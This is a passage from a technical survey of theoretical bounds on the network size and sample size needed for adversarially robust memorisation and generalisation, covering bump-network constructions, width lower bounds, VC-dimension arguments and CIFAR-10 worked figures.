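Far from the training data, where $D_i(x)$ is at least $s-2r$ for every training example, the network outputs zero, and the closest label is 1. With the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 and the usual radius of 0.031, that threshold is 0.15. The average test image lies about 0.475 from the nearest training image in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so it differs from every training image by at least that much in some pixel value. That difference exceeds the radius by about 0.444, almost three times the threshold. A typical test image therefore gets label 1 whatever it shows. Since the ten classes are equally common, the network would be right about one time in ten,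 as often as a random guess. It is a concrete version of the default-label classifier, because it robustly memorises the training set and learns nothing else.

Li and colleagues showed earlier that $\tilde O(Nd)$ parameters suffice for two classes when $\rho$ is below one half, in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The bump construction removes the logarithmic factors and works for any number of classes and every $\rho$ below 1. Its weights grow without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, because the bumps must fall to zero over a distance of $s-2r$, which shrinks. For two classes, Yu and colleagues also construct a network with on the order of $Nd\log d$ parameters whose weights stay bounded.

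### How narrow can a robust network be?

The bump network is wider than the input, and for some data sets it cannot be made much narrower when the robustness ratio is large. A network's later layers receive only the weighted sums that the first layer computes from the input. If there are fewer sums than input values, the input can move in some direction without changing any of the sums. An attacker can use that direction to make two examples with different labels indistinguishable to the network.

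A network has two inputs, and its first layer has a single unit that computes $x_1-x_2$. The origin has one label, and the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the other, so the $\ell_\infty$ separation between the two classes is 1. An attacker with radius 0.25 can move the origin to $(0.25,-0.25)$ and the point $(1,0)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$. The unit outputs 0.5 for both moved points, so the network must assign them the same label.

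Yu and colleagues use data of this kind to prove that a network narrower than $d$ cannot robustly memorise every set of $N\ge d+1$ examples. Their proof uses a ratio of 0.8. Kim and colleagues extend the result to every ratio above one half and to smaller data sets, showing that the first layer needs at least $\min\{N-1,d\}$ units. By contrast, a width of 12 is enough for ordinary memorisation in any dimension.

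Robust memorisation can also require more width in two-layer networks. A wide enough two-layer network can robustly memorise any data set at any ratio below 1. $N$ hidden units are always enough for ordinary memorisation, but Yu and colleagues show that they are not always enough for robust memorisation when there are at least five classes and more than nine examples.

Finding a small robust network can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some network of depth 2 and width 2 robustly memorises a given data set at a given radius. They translate a logical formula into a data set so that the signs of a unit's weights stand for "true" and "false", and a suitable network exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast general method for finding these networks would therefore solve a whole class of problems that nobody knows how to solve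 quickly. The bump network avoids this difficulty because it is much larger and a computer can calculate its weights directly from the data. It remains an open question whether the hardness extends to larger fixed architectures.

### Exchanging width for radius

At smaller ratios, a network can be much narrower than the input. Egosi and colleagues work out how the width $k$ limits the radius. In the $\ell_2$ norm, for $k$ between 7 and $d+5$, they prove that a network of width $k$ can robustly memorise any data set whose ratio satisfies

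$$\rho\le\frac{1}{4\sqrt e}\sqrt{\frac{k-6}{d}}\;N^{-2/(k-6)}.$$

Networks of width $d+6$ or more can robustly memorise training data at any ratio below 1. But for $k<d$, one can construct a data set that no network of width $k$, however deep, can robustly memorise at a ratio above $4832\,N^{-2/k}$.

For 50,000 examples with 3,072 values, the first formula guarantees the following:

| Width $k$ | Largest guaranteed ratio $\rho$ |
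|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000000000011 |
| 12 | 0.00018 |
| 50 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 |
| 3,078 | any value below 1 |

The first few dozen units make the most difference because the width appears in the exponent. With a fixed width, the guaranteed ratio shrinks like a power of $N$ as the data set grows, but the factor $N^{-2/k}$ stays constant if the width grows in proportion to $\log N$. Width of order $\log N is therefore necessary and sufficient to keep the radius from shrinking as examples are added, as long as the width stays below $d$ and the dimension is fixed.

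The constant 4832 makes the impossibility result weak for data sets of ordinary size. Since no ratio exceeds 1, the result excludes a width only if $4832\,N^{-2/k}$ is below 1. At $N=50{,}000$, this holds only for widths 1 and 2. The result describes how the required width grows with $N$ but gives no useful minimum width for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

The exponent $-2/k$ comes from counting pairs of examples. Two classes with $N/2$ examples each form $N^2/4$ differently labelled pairs. A linear map into $k$ dimensions sends at least one direction of any $(k+1)$-dimensional space to zero. It merges two examples if the attacker can perturb them so that their difference lies along that direction. If the examples are about $s$ apart, perturbations of size $r$ can rotate their difference by an angle of about $r/s$. The possible directions form a $k$-dimensional sphere, and it takes about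 $(s/r)^k$ pairs to cover the sphere if each pair covers the directions within that angle of its difference. The available pairs can cover the sphere once $(s/r)^k$ is about $N^2$, or equivalently once $r/s$ is about $N^{-2/k}$. The attacker can then merge some differently labelled pair whichever direction the map sends to zero.

To show what a narrow network can do, Egosi and colleagues need a first layer that maps the data into $k$ dimensions without making any balls overlap. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on dimension reduction, guarantees a linear map into a number of dimensions of order $\log N$ that almost preserves all distances between $N$ points, but the balls around those points may still overlap after the mapping.

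Suppose the data are the origin and the point $(1,0,0,\dots)$, and the map replaces the first two coordinates with the single number $x_1-x_2/r$. The distance between the two points is 1 both before and after the map is applied. But if an attacker raises the second coordinate of the second point by $r$, this number changes from 1 to $1-r/r=0$, and the perturbed point has the same image as the origin.

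Egosi and colleagues solve this with a random orthogonal projection from $d$ dimensions to $k$. The projection never lengthens a vector, so a ball of radius $r$ still fits in a ball of radius $r$ afterwards. Distances between examples shrink, typically by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. They prove that if the ratio is small enough, some projection keeps all differences between points in differently labelled balls from shrinking too much. The projected problem has only $k$ input values, for which a network with width of order $k$ is enough.

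### Parameter counts at every robustness ratio

Kim and colleagues use these ideas to bound the number of parameters needed over the whole range of $\rho$. The table gives their results for the $\ell_2$ norm, assuming there are at least as many examples as values in each input. It omits a term of order $d$ for the parameters that every network needs to process its input.

| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Enough for every data set | Necessary for some data set |
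|---|---|---|
| up to $\frac{1}{5N\sqrt d}$ | $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ | $\Omega(\sqrt N)$ |
| from there to $\frac{1}{5\sqrt d}$ | $\tilde O(Nd^{1/4}\rho^{1/2})$ with a small error; $\tilde O(N)$ without error | $\Omega(\sqrt N)$ |
| from there to 1 | $\tilde O(Nd^2\rho^4)$ | $\Omega\big(\rho^2d^2+\sqrt N\min\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\}\big)$ |

For 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each, the first boundary is at $\rho\approx0.00000007$ and the second at $\rho\approx0.0036$. In the first row, fitting the data robustly doesn't require a larger network than fitting it without robustness, but the radius is less than a ten-millionth of the largest possible radius.

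The construction in the first row projects the data into on the order of $\log N$ dimensions and lays a grid over the projected space. It assigns each grid cell an integer and stores the labels of these integers with the method of Vardi and colleagues. A ReLU network's output is continuous and cannot jump from one integer to the next, so it is wrong in thin strips along the cell boundaries. When the balls are tiny, a suitable shift of the grid keeps all of them away from the strips.

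Larger balls always touch some strips. The construction in the second row therefore handles the examples in groups and shifts the grid for each group. The balls of the current group avoid the strips, but other balls may cross them and contain errors as a result. Kim and colleagues can make the affected share of each ball's volume arbitrarily small, but not zero.

This guarantee is weaker than robust memorisation. It protects against random perturbations, which rarely land in a thin misclassified strip, but an attacker can search for the strip. The robust training error could be high even if the network misclassifies only a billionth of each ball. One can rule out every error by using the $\tilde O(N)$ parameters of Egosi and colleagues' construction, or by adding units that switch abruptly between two values.

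The construction in the third row projects the data into about $\rho^2d$ dimensions, just enough to keep the balls apart. It then processes the examples one after another, much as the bump network does. Each of the roughly $N$ steps needs layers about $\rho^2d$ wide, and a layer of that width has about $\rho^4d^2$ weights, so the total is about $Nd^2\rho^4$.

### Where the lower bounds come from

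The term $\rho^2d^2$ comes from the width of the first layer. Suppose the origin has one label and the $d$ points $e_1,\dots,e_d$ have the other, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The separation is 1, so the radius is $\rho/2$. If the first layer has $m<d$ units, its output does not change when the input moves along some subspace of at least $d-m$ dimensions. The squared distances from the points $e_j$ to this subspace average at most $m/d$, so at least one $e_j$ lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it.

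The attacker can move both the origin and $e_j$, changing the difference between them by any vector shorter than $\rho$. If $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt{m/d}$, the attacker can move this difference into the ignored space, and the network then gives both points the same output. Robust memorisation therefore needs $m\ge\rho^2d$ units. Each unit has $d$ weights, so the network needs at least $\rho^2d^2$ weights.

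The other term comes from the VC dimension. Fitting two examples with wide margins forces a network to label several other points correctly. Choose any labelling of the points $e_1,\dots,e_q$ with +1 and −1. Let $v$ be the vector whose first $q$ coordinates are these labels and whose other coordinates are zero. The two training examples are $v$ with label +1 and $-v$ with label −1.

The two examples are $2\sqrt q$ apart, so the radius is $\rho\sqrt q$. A point $e_j$ labelled +1 agrees with $v$ in coordinate $j$ and differs by 1 in the other $q-1$ coordinates, so its distance from $v$ is $\sqrt{q-1}$. A point labelled −1 is the same distance from $-v$. If $\rho\sqrt q\ge\sqrt{q-1}$, every $e_j$ lies inside or on the edge of the ball with the correct label, and continuity extends the label to the edge.

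The condition holds for $q$ up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.9$, for example, two training examples determine the labels of five other points. With $N/2$ such pairs placed far apart, a network that can robustly memorise every data set can produce every labelling of $qN/2$ points. Its VC dimension is therefore at least $qN/2$, which requires on the order of $\sqrt{qN}$ parameters or more.

Since $q$ cannot exceed $d$, this argument gives at most $\sqrt{Nd}$. Li and colleagues had already stated a lower bound of $\Omega(\sqrt{Nd})$ for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, but did not specify the ratios $\rho$ for which it holds. Kim and colleagues show that it holds in the $\ell_2$ norm when $\rho \ge \sqrt{1-1/d}$, a threshold of 0.9998 for $d=3{,}072$. The bound cannot hold at every ratio, because $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ parameters are enough when $\rho$ is tiny and $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt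 N$.

The width term matters more for datasets of ordinary size. With $\rho$ close to 1 and $d=3{,}072$, it is about 9.4 million, while the VC term is about 12,400 for 50,000 examples. The VC term would be larger only if $N$ exceeded $d^3$, or about 29 billion.

### Parameters counted in two ways

Counting weights that are zero can change a bound by a factor of $d$. Vardi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues ignore them. The table above includes them, following Kim and colleagues, because computers usually store the zeros too.

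The bump network's parameter count depends heavily on whether zero weights are included. Most of its weights are zero, since a unit that carries one pixel value forward needs only one non-zero incoming weight. At CIFAR-10 size, the network has 1.84 billion non-zero parameters. Including the zeros, the count is of order $Nd^2$, which is about 470 billion before constant factors.

Counting only non-zero weights lowers the upper bound in the third row of the table from $\tilde O(Nd^2\rho^4)$ to $\tilde O(Nd\rho^2)$. The lower bound loses its width term and keeps only the VC term, because a wide first layer may consist mostly of zeros.

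### Other norms

For general $\ell_p$ norms, Kim and colleagues compare each $\ell_p$ ball with an $\ell_2$ ball. The comparison introduces the factor

$$\gamma_p=d^{\,|1/2-1/p|},$$

which is 1 for $\ell_2$ and $\sqrt d$ for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. In the upper bounds, $\rho\gamma_p$ takes the place of $\rho$ throughout. The bounds then apply only when $\rho\gamma_p$ is below 1. For $\ell_\infty$ and $d=3{,}072$, this restricts them to ratios below 0.018. The usual CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.29 lies far outside this range, so a guarantee there has to come from a construction such as the bump network, which works directly with $\ell_\infty$ balls.

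The lower bound on width changes differently with the norm. For every $p\ge2$ it remains $\rho^2\min\{N-1,d\}$, because an $\ell_p$ ball contains the $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius, and the origin and the points $e_j$ have separation 1 in every norm. For $\ell_\infty$ it rises to $\min\{N-1,d\}$ once $\rho$ exceeds $1/2$. For $p<2$, $\rho/\gamma_p$ replaces $\rho$ in the bound. In the $\ell_1$ norm the bound is then at most $\rho^2$, which is less than one unit and so does not restrict the width.

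For every finite $p$, the VC term has $1-\rho^p$ in place of $1-\rho^2$. At a fixed ratio $\rho$ below 1, $\rho^p$ approaches zero as $p$ grows, so the term decreases towards the $\sqrt N$ of ordinary memorisation.

Egosi and colleagues' width bounds also depend on the norm. Their $s$ is an $\ell_2$ distance, so the radius for $\ell_\infty$ attacks can be at most $s/(2\sqrt d)$. The corners of a larger $\ell_\infty$ ball could reach a differently labelled ball.

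### Where the upper and lower bounds still differ

In the $\ell_2$ norm, the required width is known up to logarithmic factors when the number of examples $N$ exceeds the input dimension $d$. If $\rho^2d$ is larger than a logarithm of $N$, a width of about $\rho^2d$ is necessary on some data sets and sufficient on all of them. The required number of parameters is known only when $\rho$ is very small. For larger $\rho$, the constructions use a depth of order $N$, but no lower bound shows that this depth is necessary.

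For $\rho$ close to 1, the minimum number of non-zero parameters is known only to lie between order $\sqrt{Nd}$ and order $Nd$. With $N = 50{,}000$ examples of $d = 3{,}072$ values each, these bounds are about 12,400 and 154 million, ignoring constant factors. If zero entries are counted too, the range runs from order $d^2$, about 9.4 million, to order $Nd^2$, about 470 billion.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm at the usual CIFAR-10 ratio, the lower bound implies that the hardest data sets of this size need a first layer of at least about 260 units, or roughly 800,000 weights. CIFAR-10 itself may need fewer, since its images may not resemble the examples designed to prove the bound. Even the upper bounds grow only linearly in $N$ and polynomially in $d$, whereas Li and colleagues prove that low robust error on new data can require a network of size exponential in $d$.

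## How large must a network be to stay robust on new data?

A network that robustly fits $N$ training examples must be correct throughout the $N$ balls around them. For low robust test error, it must also be correct on the balls around nearly all the examples that could occur, which may far outnumber those in any training set. Li and colleagues prove that on some distributions, low robust test error requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input values $d$, although $\tilde O(Nd)$ parameters are enough for robust fitting. Like the bounds on fitting, these bounds concern whether any choice of weights would work, not whether training would find it.

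Unless stated otherwise, the theorems cover two classes in the unit cube with separation $s$ and attacks of radius $r<s/2$, in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

### Separated classes without further structure

The classifier $f^*$, which compares an input's distances to the two classes, has zero robust test error at every radius below $s/2$. A network does not have to reproduce it exactly. If an attacker moves an example of class $A$ by at most $r$, the value of $f^*$ at the new point is still at least

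$$1-\frac{2r}{s}=1-\rho,$$

and for class $B$ it is at most $-(1-\rho)$. A network whose output differs from $f^*$ by less than $1-\rho$ therefore has the right sign at every point an attacker can reach.

Because $f^*$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/s$, a network can approximate it by storing its values on a grid and blending them in between. Moving a distance $t$ changes $f^*$ by at most $2t/s$, so a grid spacing of about $(1-\rho)s/2$, which equals $s/2-r$, is fine enough. This leads to a network with

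$$\tilde O\left(\Big(\frac s2-r\Big)^{-d}\right)$$

parameters, apart from a constant that is also raised to the power $d$. The same distance $s/2-r$ limited how far a new example could lie from the training data in the coverage argument. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.075, and the bound is then a number with more than 3,400 digits, even with the constant set to one.

No construction can avoid exponential growth in $d$ for all separated classes. Every labelling of a grid of points with spacing $s$ throughout the cube yields two classes at least $s$ apart, so a family of networks that handles all separated classes must be able to produce every labelling. Its VC dimension is therefore at least the number of grid points, which is more than $(1/s)^d$. Since networks with $M$ parameters have a VC dimension of at most order $M^2\log M$, $M$ must be at least of order $s^{-d/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

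This argument involves no attack, so even perfect ordinary accuracy can require a network of exponential size. In practice, though, networks of moderate size label most new pictures correctly, so Li and colleagues conclude that separation alone is too weak an assumption. Their main theorem adds an assumption that makes ordinary classification as easy as possible.

### When one cut is accurate but not robust

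Two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane, the $d$-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, has one class on each side. A linear classifier has only $d+1$ parameters, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one with ordinary test error below $\beta$ using on the order of $d/\beta^2$ examples.

The main theorem fixes a small separation $s$ and allows any robustness ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In every dimension $d$, there are two linearly separable classes, at least $s$ apart, on which every ReLU network with fewer than about

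$$s^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust test error of at least $C\mu$ at radius $r=\rho s/2$. Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$. The number $\mu$ describes how evenly the distribution covers the examples: every set of examples must have at least $\mu$ times the probability it would have if all examples were equally likely. For the uniform distribution $\mu=1$, and the proof works with $C=1/10$, so at least 10% of new examples are vulnerable.

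For example, let $d=2$ and $s=0.1$, and consider ten points in the unit square with horizontal positions $0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. A coin toss determines each point's height, 0.51 for heads or 0.49 for tails. The upper points form one class and the lower points the other. A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, and any two points are at least 0.1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

If the attacker can now move each point by up to 0.04, the perturbation sets are squares with side 0.08. They do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but every square straddles the line. The boundary between the labels must pass below the squares of the upper points and above those of the lower points. Whenever two neighbours have different labels, the boundary must cross the line in the 0.02-wide gap between their squares. If heads and tails alternate, it crosses nine times.

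In $d$ dimensions, the construction starts from a grid of $K^{d-1}$ points on the hyperplane where the last coordinate is $1/2$, where $K$ is $1/s$ rounded down. Each point gets an arbitrary label and moves up or down by at most $r$, depending on its label. The last coordinate alone then reveals the class. But an attacker can move any example back to the hyperplane, which removes this information, so a robust classifier must reproduce the arbitrary labelling on the hyperplane itself.

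Prach and Lampert's example of strings ending in a tiny number uses the same idea, but the difficulty there is learning the hidden labelling from a sample, whereas here it is representing the labelling at all. For the $\ell_2$ norm, Li and colleagues replace the grid with points at least $s$ apart in a $(d-1)$-dimensional unit ball, which can hold at least $s^{-(d-1)}$ such points.

### From labellings to parameters

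Let $n=K^{d-1}$ be the number of grid points, and suppose that for every labelling of these points, some network with at most $M$ parameters has zero robust test error. Then networks of this size can produce all $2^n$ labellings.

The standard bound on VC dimension applies to a single architecture, but networks with $M$ parameters can have many different shapes. The proof therefore embeds them all in one enveloping network with $M-1$ hidden layers of $M$ units each, which has at most $M^3$ parameters. With $W=M^3$ parameters, its VC dimension is at most of order $W^2=M^6$, up to a logarithm, so $M^6$ must be at least of order $n$, and

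$$M\gtrsim n^{1/6}=K^{(d-1)/6}.$$

The 6 in the exponent comes from the proof method. The enveloping network has only about $M$ layers, and a network of depth $L$ has VC dimension at most of order $WL\log W$. Using this bound gives $M^4$ instead of $M^6$ and improves the exponent to $(d-1)/4$, up to a logarithmic factor, but the growth is still exponential.

The following table shows the original bound for $s=0.1$, with all constants set to one.

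| Input values $d$ | Possible examples $K^{d-1}$ | Parameters of the linear classifier | Lower bound for a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 13 | $10^{12}$ | 14 | 100 |
| 61 | $10^{60}$ | 62 | $10^{10}$ |
| 3,072 | $10^{3071}$ | 3,073 | about $10^{512}$ |

The theorem also covers networks that err on a few examples, but the proof needs an extra counting step. Suppose that for every labelling some network is robust on at least 90% of the examples. Each labelling then gives many sets of $V=n/2$ points that the network labels correctly. A given set with given labels can come from at most $2^{n-V}$ labellings of the whole grid, since only the labels outside the set can vary. Dividing the total number of pairs of a labelling and a correctly labelled set by $2^{n-V}$, and then by the number of sets of size $V$, shows that the networks can label some set of $V$ points in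 at least $1.6^V$ ways. A class of VC dimension $D$ can label $V$ points in at most $(eV/D)^D$ ways, so $D$ must be at least $V/10$, or $n/20$. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The proof for ReLU networks also works for networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial units, because it only requires the VC dimension to grow polynomially with the number of parameters.

### What makes the construction hard

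Robust fitting takes $\tilde O(Nd)$ parameters for $N$ training examples, whereas low robust test error takes exponentially many because there are $K^{d-1}$ possible examples and their labels follow no rule that would let a network handle them together. If the training set contained all $K^{d-1}$ examples, robust fitting and zero robust test error would be the same task. The bump network would accomplish it with on the order of $d$ parameters per example, so a new example needs no more parameters than a training example.

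The contrast between ordinary and robust classification is more informative because it concerns the same examples. One cut labels all $K^{d-1}$ of them correctly, but a network must be exponentially large to label them robustly.

This contrast depends on how far the examples lie from the cut. In the construction, that distance is at most $r$. If it were larger, no attack could move an example across the cut, and the linear classifier would itself be robust. The separation $s$ does not prevent such attacks, because it measures the distance to the nearest example of the other class, which lies to the side rather than directly across the cut.

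The network size needed also depends on the labelling. Suppose $K$ is even and all grid points in the left half move up while all those in the right half move down. A vertical cut between the halves then has a margin of at least $s/2$, so a linear classifier is robust. But such simple labellings are rare. Networks with VC dimension $n/100$ can produce at most $2^{0.09n}$ labellings of the grid. For each of these, at most $2^{0.47n}$ labellings agree with it on at least 90% of the points, so at most $2^{0.56n}$ of the $2^n$ possible labellings are that close to one the networks can produce. If the labelling is chosen by coin tosses, there is therefore almost certainly no small robust network for it.

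Finally, the distribution must spread its probability widely. If a million examples had 95% of the probability, a network could robustly fit those and have a robust test error of at most 5%. The theorem would still apply, but $\mu$ would be at most about 0.05, and its lower bound on the error would fall to half a percent or less.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

If the data lie on a surface of dimension $k$, much smaller than $d$, the network can be smaller. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound of

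$$\tilde O\left(\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{s/2-r}\Big)^{\tilde k}\right),\qquad \tilde k=O(k\log d),$$

for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The surface must be smooth and limited in curvature, and small networks must be able to compute a division of it into overlapping patches. The construction projects each patch at random into $\tilde k$ dimensions, which preserves the distances between its points up to scale and a small error. It approximates $f^*$ in the projected space and then combines the patches.

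Li and colleagues summarise this size as $\exp(O(k))$, but both the base and the exponent also grow with $d$. They cite earlier work that compressed the 784 pixel values of MNIST digits to about ten numbers. For $k=10$, MNIST's separation and a radius of 0.1, assuming that the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface reduces the bound from about $10^{448}$ to about $10^{134}$, if every hidden constant is one. Even the smaller figure is too large to be a useful guide to the size of a real network.

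The upper bound also assumes that the attacker can only choose points on the surface. An attack that changes pixel values will usually produce a point off the surface, where the network may be wrong everywhere. The theorem therefore does not guarantee robustness to the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

The corresponding lower bound is of order

$$\left(s\sqrt{\frac dk}\right)^{-k/2}$$

for surfaces with non-negative Ricci curvature, a condition that limits how quickly volume grows with distance. The proof places as many points as possible on the surface, more than $s$ apart, labels them arbitrarily and bounds the VC dimension as before. It uses only the labels at the points themselves, so the bound applies equally to ordinary accuracy and does not isolate the cost of robustness. It also says nothing unless $k$ exceeds $s^2d$. That threshold is 426 for MNIST, far above ten, and 138 for CIFAR-10.

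The main theorem implies a bound specific to robustness. If we build the theorem's construction in $k$ dimensions and hold the other $d-k$ inputs constant, the data lie on a flat $k$-dimensional surface and one cut still separates the classes. But a robust network needs on the order of $s^{-(k-1)/6}$ parameters, even if the attacker stays on the surface. Lowering the data's dimension therefore replaces $d$ with $k$ in the exponent, but the worst-case growth is still exponential.

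### Weaker assumptions and smaller networks

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) had already shown exponential gaps of this kind. It gave examples in which a simple classifier is accurate even under random $\ell_\infty$ noise, every simple classifier fails under adversarial attack, and robust classifiers exist but must be exponentially more complex. Nakkiran suggested that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may come from the limits of current classifiers rather than from the task.

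Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support this view with a result for classifiers of unlimited complexity. They compare the decision regions of a robust classifier with those of the most accurate classifier possible. For attack radius $r$, the regions differ by a distance of at most order $\sqrt r$, or order $r$ when the most accurate classifier has a regular enough boundary. The result holds for every norm, but it does not give the network size needed to represent the robust classifier.

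Li and Li replace linear separability with the weaker assumption that some network of polynomial size is accurate on ordinary examples but not robust. They prove that overwriting this network's answers on the training balls, as described earlier, takes only $\tilde O(Nd)$ additional parameters, whereas a robust network may again need exponential size. This lower bound is no stronger than the original, because it requires only one hard distribution that meets the weaker assumption, and the linearly separable construction already provides one.

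None of these bounds involves training. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) relates what two-layer networks can represent to what training finds when it minimises an ordinary loss. Suppose networks of a certain width can confidently fit a typical sample, but not the sample together with a suitably perturbed copy of each example. Then even wider networks that minimise the loss on the original sample have limited robust accuracy. The paper gives Li and colleagues' construction as a case where a small perturbation has this effect. The guaranteed drop in robust accuracy can be small, since the bound divides it by both the input dimension and the width.

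Some data allow small robust networks. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study data that form $m$ clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_m$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another. A two-layer network can assign one hidden unit to each cluster:

$$\sigma\left(\frac{4}{d}\,c_j\cdot x-2\right).$$

For an input near $c_j$, the product $c_j\cdot x$ is about $d$, so the unit outputs about 2. For an input from any other cluster, the product is small and the unit outputs zero. The network adds the outputs for clusters of one class and subtracts those for the other. Since only one unit is active near a typical example, an attacker must move the example far to change the output's sign. For large enough $d$, almost every new example keeps its label under any $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\sqrt d/8$.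 The network has only about $md$ parameters.

Ordinary training does not find this network. Frei and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters and gradient flow reaches a low training loss, it approaches a network that labels new examples correctly. Perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can still fool that network. This result holds at any width, so a larger network would not help.

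### What the bounds imply for photographs

Inserting the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 into the main theorem gives $K=4$ and a lower bound of about $10^{308}$ parameters, ignoring constants. Some datasets with this separation require a network that large, but not necessarily CIFAR-10, whose labels are not random.

Photographs would behave like the construction only if a small perturbation erased any simple cue to the class and the remaining information determined the label through a rule with no compact description. People still recognise most pictures after perturbations of the usual size, which suggests that a rule of manageable size exists for most of them. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people lose the original label on some attacked images, which limits this argument but does not overturn it.

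Yang and colleagues attributed poor robust accuracy to training methods, whereas Li and colleagues conjecture that practical networks have too little expressive power. Their theorem shows that separation between classes does not rule out this explanation, but it provides no evidence that photographs are a hard case.

Whether a robust classifier exists also depends on where the data lie. Some impossibility arguments assume that each class spreads its probability smoothly over a high-dimensional space, so that most of it lies close to any boundary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that these arguments do not apply when the probability is concentrated in small regions. If those regions are also well separated, it is reasonable to expect that a robust classifier exists, but how large a network it would need is a separate question.

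### When do memorising networks generalise at all?

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, study when fitting every training label leads to ordinary accuracy on new data. They consider two classes in the unit cube separated by a positive $\ell_2$ distance. Robust test error is never lower than ordinary test error, so their negative results also apply to robustness.

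A narrow network can memorise its training data and still do poorly on new data. For any method that always produces memorising networks of width at most $w$, there is a distribution with more than $w$ input values on which its networks have an accuracy of at most 51%, however many training examples they fit.

Using very few parameters is also risky. For any distribution with bounded density and any training set, there is a memorising network with on the order of $d+\sqrt N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, whose accuracy on new data is at most 51%. The construction follows the compact networks described earlier. Memorisation leaves their outputs away from the training points largely unconstrained, so the construction can make those outputs wrong as often as possible. Other memorising networks of the same size may do better, but fitting the training data does not guarantee higher accuracy.

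If a distribution $\mathcal D$ has separated classes, the number of parameters a network needs to fit a sample from it is at most some number $N_{\mathcal D}$, however large the sample. The proof uses robust memorisation. Only a limited number of points in the cube can all be at least a fixed distance apart, so every sample has a subset of limited size such that each remaining example is close to one in the subset. A network that robustly memorises this subset at a suitable radius also labels the remaining examples correctly.

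Networks this small generalise once the sample size reaches about $N_{\mathcal D}^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Yu and colleagues also prove that no memorisation method can guarantee generalisation on all distributions from substantially fewer examples. For some distributions, the required sample size is exponential in $d$. No polynomial-time algorithm can always find such small networks unless P equals NP.

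A larger network makes the computation feasible. Yu and colleagues construct a memorising network with $O(N^2d)$ parameters in polynomial time, by enclosing training examples of the same label in convex regions and giving each region that label. Its guarantee on new data depends on how well the training examples cover the distribution. Around each possible example, they draw a ball whose radius is the example's distance to the other class divided by 3.1. Let $S_{\mathcal D}$ be the smallest number of these balls that covers the distribution. About $S_{\mathcal D}\log S_{\mathcal D}$ training examples are then enough for any fixed accuracy below 100%.

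The divisor must exceed 3 so that a new example is always closer to a training example with its own label than to any example of the other class. With a divisor of 3.1, a new example and a training example in the same ball are at most $2\ell/3.1$, or $0.65\ell$, apart, while every example of the other class is at least $\ell-\ell/3.1$, or $0.68\ell$, from the new one.

In general, the only upper bound on $S_{\mathcal D}$ is exponential in the dimension. For ten input values and a separation of 1, the bound is about $10^{18}$. On CIFAR-10, the constructed network had lower test accuracy than one trained by stochastic gradient descent.

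## How many training examples does robustness on new data need?

Even when a network is large enough to be robust on new data, training must still find suitable weights from a finite sample. In some problems, a sample large enough for ordinary accuracy is much too small for robustness. The best-known example has only two round clouds of points, so we can calculate the difference in required sample size almost by hand.

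### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study inputs of the form

$$x=y\,\theta+\nu g.$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, and $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. One class forms a cloud around $\theta$ and the other around $-\theta$. The coordinates of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and $\nu$ is the size of the noise in each coordinate. The noise may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions it can far exceed the signal in any single coordinate.

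A simple learner estimates $\theta$ by averaging its examples, after flipping the sign of those labelled −1:

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i=\theta+\frac{\nu}{\sqrt N}\,h,$$

where $h$ is again standard normal noise. It labels a new input by the sign of the score $w\cdot x$.

A single example leaves an error of about $\nu$ in every value of $w$, but these errors mostly cancel when the learner adds up the score. For a new example of class +1, the signal contributes $\|\theta\|_2^2=d$. The products of the noise in $w$ and the noise in $x$ have random signs, so they add up to only about $\nu^2\sqrt d$. If $\nu$ is well below $d^{1/4}$, the signal is much larger than this noise, and one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

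Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the errors no longer cancel. The attacker moves every input value by $r$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$r\sum_j|w_j|=r\|w\|_1.$$

An error in a weight usually increases this sum, whether the error is positive or negative. When the errors dominate, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\,\nu/\sqrt N$. The attack's effect is then smaller than the signal $d$ only if $N$ is at least of order $r^2\nu^2$. With $\nu$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, $N$ must be at least of order $r^2\sqrt d$.

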